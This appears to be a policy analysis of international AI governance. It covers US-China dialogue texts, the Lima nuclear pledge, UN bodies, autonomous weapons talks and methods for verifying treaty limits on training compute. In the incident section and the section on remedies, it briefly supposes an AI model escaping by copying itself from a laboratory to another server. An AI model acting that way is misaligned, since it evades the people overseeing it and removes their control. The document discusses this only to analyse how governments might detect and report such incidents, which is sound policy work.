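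The thresholds were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, but governments never agreed on any. Instead, the hosts offered a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which dealt mainly with access for poorer countries, jobs, energy and competition. The focus on access suited China, which has long presented unequal access as the main injustice of AI. Britain refused to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American delegation gave no formal reason, but Vance had just told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The two refusals therefore had nearly opposite motives, although newspapers reported them together.

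The United States joined the signatories again a year later in New Delhi, when it endorsed a declaration that contained only voluntary initiatives. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories almost tripled, and mentions of catastrophe almost disappeared from the text. Part of the growth came from inviting more governments, so some of the new signatories might have accepted the Bletchley wording too.

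### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words. It remains the two countries' clearest agreement on AI.

Earlier attempts at a broader conversation between the United States and China had gone badly. In May 2024, officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The group did not meet again under Biden. That September, at a meeting in Seoul, China declined to endorse a "blueprint" for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported.

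The Lima pledge was easier to agree on because neither country had to give up much. American policy already required human involvement in nuclear decisions, and Chinese leaders probably don't want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without the party's approval. But the pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret the radar and satellite data and generate a warning of incoming missiles, and a president would then have perhaps ten minutes to respond. Neither country can check what software the other uses in its warning centres.

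Russia has made no matching public pledge, though the Shenzhen summit was an opportunity to ask for one. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to talk about nuclear risks, but set no timetable (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) highlights UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI.

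### The UN and its rivals

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries acquire the technology. Each country backed the other's resolution. Both resolutions exclude military AI, and neither requires anyone to test a model for loss of control.

The Assembly then created two permanent bodies in August 2025. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments and others exchange views. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Both remits again exclude military AI.

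In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can only write reports, which suggests that the Trump administration objects more to the UN writing them than to anything the scientists might find.

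The only binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. The EU and the Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but China and Russia have not. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States will not be bound unless it ratifies the treaty, which is unlikely under Trump.

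China has meanwhile sought support outside Western groups. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes China, Russia and the UAE as well as democracies such as Brazil and India, called for the UN to lead on AI governance. Later that month Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai body that Xi promoted in his speech in July 2026. It is meant to coordinate countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to spread skills and computing power to developing countries, the members Beijing most wants to attract. Control of advanced models is at most a secondary aim. Washington, which would not accept a UN panel, is also unlikely to negotiate in an organisation founded by China.

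### Two texts from the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials resumed direct talks on AI in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. "First" counts only sessions under the trade mechanism, so it excludes the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

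Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The visit ended "without a formal AI agreement", according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group. That night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

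ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together. Their wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it, which makes the differences more interesting.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | The countries "established" the dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of it | Washington presents it as done, Beijing as agreed |
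| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Each uses its own term |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | Both leave the risks open |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Only the American wording allows an earlier date |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Neither defines an incident |

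*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list doesn't include this agreement or use the term. Until Trump issued an order equating "Super Intelligence" with AI a few days later, American officials had not legally defined the subject of the dialogue. The two governments probably mean the same systems, but a diplomat could use the older meaning of the American term to argue that the channel covers only superhuman AI, which would exclude every incident so far.

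Officials also described different purposes for the talks. In his meeting with Trump, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", a phrase that leaves out AI acting on its own. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

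#### What would count as an incident?

American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, gave a different test, writing that both sides would need to know at once if a model escaped or got out of control. They would have to settle which behaviour counts as serious, how quickly to report it, what to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time for these details in September, so they were left for November. The text appears on Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("Yuyuan Tantian: What the US and China Will Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue").

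The two tests would often give different results. Suppose a Chinese model copies itself from a laboratory to a university server in Shanghai and does no damage. This escape would meet the Chinese description, but an American official might see no threat to national security. Now suppose a gang uses an American model to shut down a Chinese port. That threatens security, but the model has done what its users wanted. Each government could fail to report one of these cases and still believe it had kept its promise.

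### Did the November round take place?

There is no public record that it did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a gala in New York on 10 November that work on a new round had begun, on Trump's orders. According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("US Treasury Secretary: The United States and China Start a New Round of AI Dialogue"), he said the aim was to protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. "Begun" could refer to preparations or to a first meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that the agenda covered human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment. If so, the agenda was more ambitious than the September text, because a shared method of assessment would require the two sides to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

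A week later the talks were still due, and no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), a 24 November opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the round as planned for that month. He wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

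By early December, neither government had announced a meeting. Officials may have met privately, counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, or missed the date. The 2024 dialogue lapsed after one session, so silence is a worse sign than it would be for an established forum.

### What each side recorded in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither government has published a list of these guardrails.

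Bessent gave the most specific account the next day on the television channel CNBC. He called it one of the trip's major achievements that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, which would have very different effects:

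- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Read literally, this would cover a drone that picks its own target.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The drone might now be allowed, depending on the meaning of "major".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved an attack at breakfast would satisfy this, even if drones chose every target afterwards.

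The Chinese record contains none of these. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's report, in which Xi said that the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua recorded some agreements, such as one to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but it reported AI only as something each leader had talked about. It also kept each leader's term, "AI" for Xi and "super intelligence" for Trump.

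This doesn't prove that Bessent made the agreement up, since Chinese summaries often leave out whatever the foreign side most wants to advertise, and Beijing had accepted a narrower pledge in Lima. But both governments published the sentence in Lima, and only one did after Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. For now, the agreement is best treated as an American official's description of a conversation.

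The leaders differed more in their other remarks that week. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

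APEC itself produced a milder result. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired its senior officials, said the members had reached a consensus on AI and were focusing on safe deployment and responsible use (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

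### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The decision came after 13 years of discussion and gives experts two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the governments left open whether the text will be legally binding.

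The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum, a UN convention on conventional weapons, works by consensus, so either country could have blocked the decision. Their positions have moved closer. In December 2024, the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and Russia voted against it. A year later, both voted against its successor.

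China's position shows how much the effect of a ban depends on how it defines the weapons. In a 2018 paper for the talks, China's diplomats described the weapons that most concerned them as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once started, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop, so a ban based on that definition would require armies to give up almost nothing. It would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off.

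### What made agreement possible

Washington and Beijing have agreed to two kinds of text. Some cover a single decision that neither government wanted to leave to AI, such as the use of nuclear weapons in the Lima pledge. Others, such as the New Delhi declaration, are broad but contain no specific commitments. When a text was both broad and fairly demanding, one of the two governments usually did not sign. China, for example, did not endorse the Seoul thresholds. The Bletchley declaration was an exception in naming catastrophic harm, but its signatories agreed only to study the problem.

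Refusals to join these agreements do not follow regime type. The United States rejected the Paris statement that China and the EU signed, and it joined Russia in opposing binding rules on weapons. China and Russia supported the UN panel that the United States opposed. A government's attitude to the forum and how much freedom of action it would lose explain these choices better than whether it is democratic.

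Vague wording also made agreement easier. Xi can sign a promise of "human control" and mean control by a state that the party leads, while an American president can mean control by military commanders or by companies that police themselves. A word such as "incident" likewise lets officials agree before they have settled what they fear. In an emergency, though, this vagueness can leave one side expecting a call that the other does not think it has to make. The Lima pledge has less of this problem because everyone knows what it means to launch a nuclear missile.

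None of these agreements required a government to let foreigners check its compliance. The closest thing to outside checking is the American conditions on chips sold to the Gulf. These conditions do not include testing models, but they show that governments will accept some scrutiny in exchange for something they badly want. It would be harder to make the same deal with Beijing. According to Bessent, Chinese firms have ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia is still allowed to sell them, because China is trying to build its own.

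## What do the differences in framing mean for a binding safety agreement?

Governments can sign a binding treaty without agreeing on what makes AI dangerous, but each has to believe that the treaty would reduce some danger it cares about and that it could detect a rival's cheating in time to respond. The differences in framing make the first condition hard to meet for Russia and for an American president who expects to win an AI race. The second is hard for every government because the tools for checking what happens inside a data centre are mostly unfinished.

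### When is it worth joining?

A state gains from joining an agreement if:

*fall in the chance of catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > expected loss from the other side's cheating + gains forgone*

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a country a loss of 100 units, and its leaders believe an agreement would cut the probability by 5 percentage points. The expected benefit of the agreement is then 5 units. They also see a 10% chance that the other side cheats and inflicts a loss of 20, which is an expected loss of 2, and they would give up 1 unit of profit or military advantage by joining. The benefit of 5 exceeds the total expected loss of 3, so they join. Leaders who expected the probability to fall by only 1 point would refuse, because their benefit would be 1 and their expected loss would still be 3.

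Better verification makes cheating less likely to succeed. In the table, inspections cut the chance of a damaging breach from 10% to 2%. The last row adds the harm that inspections can do by exposing a country's secrets.

| What the leaders expect | Benefit | Loss from cheating | Gains forgone | Secrets exposed | Do they join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point fall, no inspections | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
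| 1-point fall, no inspections | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1-point fall, inspections | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2-point fall, no inspections | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2-point fall, inspections | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2-point fall, intrusive inspections | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | No |

Inspections can persuade a government that half believes in the danger to join an agreement. They don't persuade a sceptical government, which would gain nothing from the agreement even if cheating were impossible. Firm believers need inspections least because they can accept a higher chance of cheating. Leaders who expect the agreement to cut the risk by 5 percentage points can accept any chance of cheating below 20%, but those who expect a 2-point cut need it to be below 5%. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly assumes that verifiability and sovereignty matter less to states that believe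 strongly in the risk.

A government's framing affects several of these numbers. Russian strategy documents barely mention loss of control, so officials who share that framing would put the benefit of preventing it near zero. Trump told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and a president who believes that will count a lost victory among the gains he gives up by joining. If this raises those gains from 1 to 5, he loses 7 by joining, and he refuses even if he accepts the 5-point fall.

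Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. By this formula, a state that pauses alone loses security, but states that pause together may not. If ψ is 1 and both sides give up 10 units of capability, each loses 10 units of security from its own cut and gains 10 from its rival's, so neither is less secure and both face less risk from the technology. Each side still has to make sure that the other has stopped.

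#### Different fears, one rule

The sum doesn't depend on why a government expects the risk to fall, so two governments can disagree about the main danger and still agree to a treaty if one rule covers both dangers. Suppose Washington expects 4 of its 5 points of risk reduction to come from stopping terrorists and 1 from keeping AI under control, while Beijing expects the reverse. A treaty that only stops models from helping to make weapons is worth 4 points to Washington but only 1 to Beijing, so Beijing refuses. A treaty that makes both countries test large models for both dangers is worth 5 points to each.

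Arms control has gone ahead before without its supporters settling on what it was for. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time.

### Two Soviet promises

In 1972 the Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet government then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

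In 1987 the Soviet government signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the United States. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. For several years, the Soviet Union destroyed missiles in front of Americans while it secretly continued to develop germ weapons. Regime type can't explain the difference, because the same regime and leader were responsible for both. Inspection probably explains much of it, though missiles are also easier to count than microbes, and Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted to end the arms race.

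The later history of the INF Treaty also fits this explanation. Its inspections expired in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

Negotiators could not easily add inspections to the germ weapons ban. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, often in a plant full of commercial secrets. Talks on verification also failed because of political disputes, including those over export controls and research on defences against germ weapons.

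#### When monitoring threatens security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general theory of this problem. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to attack or win an arms race. When no level of access meets both requirements, the countries can't reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

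In the first round of INF talks, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The second round succeeded with narrower access. One American solution was a sensor at the factory gate that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

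Iraq is a cautionary case because American officials took Saddam Hussein's refusals to admit inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, but he still blocked inspectors from his palaces and from the office that guarded him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared a coup more than exposure, and with reason, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

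The same misunderstanding could occur with China. Chen Yixin, its security minister, wants to protect party rule from AI, and some of the data centres that inspectors would want to see may also run censorship or surveillance systems. In the table's terms, a government that fears for its survival has more to lose from exposed secrets, so it might refuse inspectors even if it intends to obey the treaty.

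### Does democracy make a promise more credible?

The standard argument that regime type matters comes from Fearon (1994). *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* uses the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down, and suggests that this damage is greater in democracies.

But party elites can impose this cost too, and Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, found that democracies have no significant advantage over most autocracies. She argues that a leader's word is credible if some domestic group can coordinate to punish the leader, the group disapproves of backing down, and foreigners can see that it might act. Soviet party officials met the first condition in 1964, when they removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the help of the secret police. Her exceptions are unstable autocracies, new democracies,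 some monarchies and personalist regimes, where one person controls the means of punishment. They probably include Russia and some of the Gulf states.

China's credibility is harder to judge. As a party state it should be able to make credible promises, but Wen, in *The Personalist Republic of China*, argues that Xi has put loyalty to himself above retirement ages and collective decisions. If Wen is right, Beijing's promises are less credible than those of the average party regime. Personal rule also creates an information problem. Weeks, quoted in the Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Dealing with Autocrats*, said that fear in autocracies "constrains information flows", so a leader could sincerely promise restraint and be the last to learn that a laboratory had broken the promise.

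Ordinary Chinese citizens seem to care whether their government keeps its promises. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen, 2021) found in survey experiments that they disapproved of a government that made empty threats and commitments. But *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports that they also approved of vague bluster, so a leader can avoid this disapproval by making only vague promises, such as "human control".

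A bigger problem with applying the theory to an AI safety agreement is that nearly all the evidence concerns threats of force, which everyone can see a leader abandon. Audiences can't punish a leader for a secret training run until somebody discovers it. Later researchers who searched crises since 1945 also found hardly any clear cases of audience costs at work.

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) found that democracies have been about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trading arrangements since the Second World War, and that pairs of democracies have been about four times as likely to do so as pairs of autocracies. The paper's explanation is that voters cannot tell whether prices rose because of bad luck or because the government sold trade protection to its friends. An agreement lets honest leaders show voters that they are not doing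 this, since foreign partners will complain publicly if they cheat.

That mechanism does not transfer well to AI. Exporters notice a new tariff because they have to pay it, but a foreign government may never notice a hidden model. The two countries that matter most are also a democracy and an autocracy. In *Political Regimes and International Trade*, Dai (2002) disputed an earlier paper by the same three scholars, showing that two democracies do not always agree on lower trade barriers than a mixed pair would, and that the result depends on what the leaders want.

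### Which remedies each government would reject

All five governments name criminal or terrorist use of AI as a threat, so AI help with making biological weapons is probably the easiest danger to cover in a treaty. The governments could agree on common tests for it and on protecting models from theft. Protection from theft would also reduce the risk of losing control of a model, because security that keeps thieves from copying a model out of a data centre also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. The treaty would have to leave out political speech, since China counts some of it as malicious use and the United States does not.

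Agreeing on remedies is harder. The table infers from each government's framing what it would probably refuse and what it might sign instead.

| | Would probably refuse | Because its texts | Might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Export controls as the means of enforcement; inspectors in security agencies | Treat restrictions as containment and protect party rule | Equal limits, checked at declared data centres |
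| United States | A world regulator; a pause that gives up its lead | Present AI as a race | A two-country deal to give warning of large training runs |
| EU | Secret enforcement that no court can review | Protect fundamental rights through law | Inspections with legal safeguards |
| Russia | Chips that foreigners can switch off | Warn of a foreigner pressing a button | Monitoring devices it helped to design |
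| Gulf states | A freeze on new data centres | Treat AI as a source of growth | Inspections in exchange for chips |

Several of these refusals conflict with what researchers propose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed plans for enforcing an AI agreement. Seven include on-site inspectors, four a way to switch chips off remotely, and three export controls on AI chips.

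Incentives could persuade some governments to join a binding agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals under which members would share in AI's benefits and restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack a safety certificate. Trade restrictions would put real pressure on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose plans depend on foreign chips and customers. They would affect Russia less, since it is already under sanctions. China would probably see them as another American blockade unless it had helped write the rules.

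### Checking limits on training

Most of the proposals focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing did what it claimed, and that the country has no undeclared computing. They describe six largely independent ways of doing this:

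- **Chip features.** Chips keep secure records of what they ran.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have examined intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing used.
- **Whistleblowers.** Staff can report violations confidentially.
- **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
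- **Intelligence.** Each country keeps spying on the other.

Only the last three methods were close to ready in 2025, and they depend on people. Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could evade the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblowing is also likely to be least effective in a state that can imprison a whistleblower's family, which is where it is most needed.

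Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, develop the first method, which would attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. To detect sabotage during manufacturing, inspectors would take apart one device in every thousand. If someone had added 1,000 doctored devices, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^1000).

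Rival blocs might not trust a single design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This would prevent either bloc from faking a result, but it would also let either one disable the device by making its own processor disagree, which is what Putin fears. Russia and China would more readily accept a version that only recorded violations, though it would no longer stop a forbidden training run by itself.

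#### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones is technically feasible, since one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips and another makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The hardest part is finding chips that a country already has and hides. They report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading chips to an owner, but placed only 15% in identified buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked for large sites, so an intelligence agency would do better.

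Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the cluster reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days and Biden's old threshold of 10^26 in about 290. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then in a little over three years the same cluster could take a month to train a model as capable as one that would take it nearly ten months today.

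In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) accept that limits on large training runs are imprecise. Much of the danger may come from later improvements to a finished model or from how much computing it uses when it runs. They still see some value in slowing a race during a period of very rapid progress.

#### How long could a pause last?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates when two rivals would stop finding a pause worthwhile. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader, because a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and the pause stops new advances it could learn from. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

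The leader therefore has less and less time to respond and needs more monitoring to deter a breakout. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the follower could catch up in under 6.89 months. This happens in month 18.9, and the pause ends. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

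These dates come from assumed payoffs and a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, and including the secrets that monitoring exposes would shorten the pause. A more robust conclusion is that a treaty that stops training but lets chips pile up gets harder to keep every month, which is an argument for limiting chip production too. Only two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a limit.

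#### Warning before limits

Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep racing to develop AI, but neither would be caught by surprise. This bargain suits the American framing better than a pause does. It would still fail if the leading country expected a short lead to become permanent, because that country would then want to surprise the other.

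Even this bargain needs an agreed standard of proof. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, though neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects similar disputes over AI. He adds that better analysis of monitoring data catches more cheating but also reveals more about a rival's laboratories, so the rival will want to share less data. As a partial solution, he wants monitors that report only the information needed to check compliance, as the sensor at the missile factory did, and joint tests of such tools before negotiating positions become fixed.

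### Secret cheating and open exit

The case against trusting authoritarian states has evidence behind it. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior scientist defected until 1989. By contrast, when CIA staff kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that President Nixon had ordered destroyed, a Senate committee exposed them within a few years. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. China can learn a lot about American data centres from planning permits and company accounts, while the United States would need more inspectors in China to learn as much.

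But this is a reason to include inspections in a treaty, and it doesn't show that such a treaty would fail. American negotiators did not need to trust the Soviet Union in 1987 because the INF Treaty let the United States inspect Soviet missile sites. Washington should expect less from a pledge without monitoring, such as the one on nuclear decisions.

Elections create another kind of unreliability. George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002. Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and he cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether an American commitment will outlast the president who made it. But autocrats also abandon commitments, and they can do so without an election. Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of the New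 START nuclear treaty in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes.

Openly leaving an agreement usually does less damage than secretly cheating on it, because the other side can respond at once. As an illustration, suppose one partner has a 10% chance of cheating secretly and causing a loss of 20, while another has a 30% chance of quitting with enough notice to limit the loss to 5. The expected loss is 2 from the first partner and 1.5 from the second, so the second is safer even though it is three times as likely to break the deal.

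Inspections make it harder for a country to cheat on a treaty in secret. If two-thirds of the Senate approved the treaty and a statute put its rules into American law, a new president would also find it harder to drop them suddenly. A president could still withdraw, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2. That treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. An AI treaty could require the same, but inspectors would have to stay for the whole notice period. Otherwise, the departing country could use those six months to train AI models in secret.
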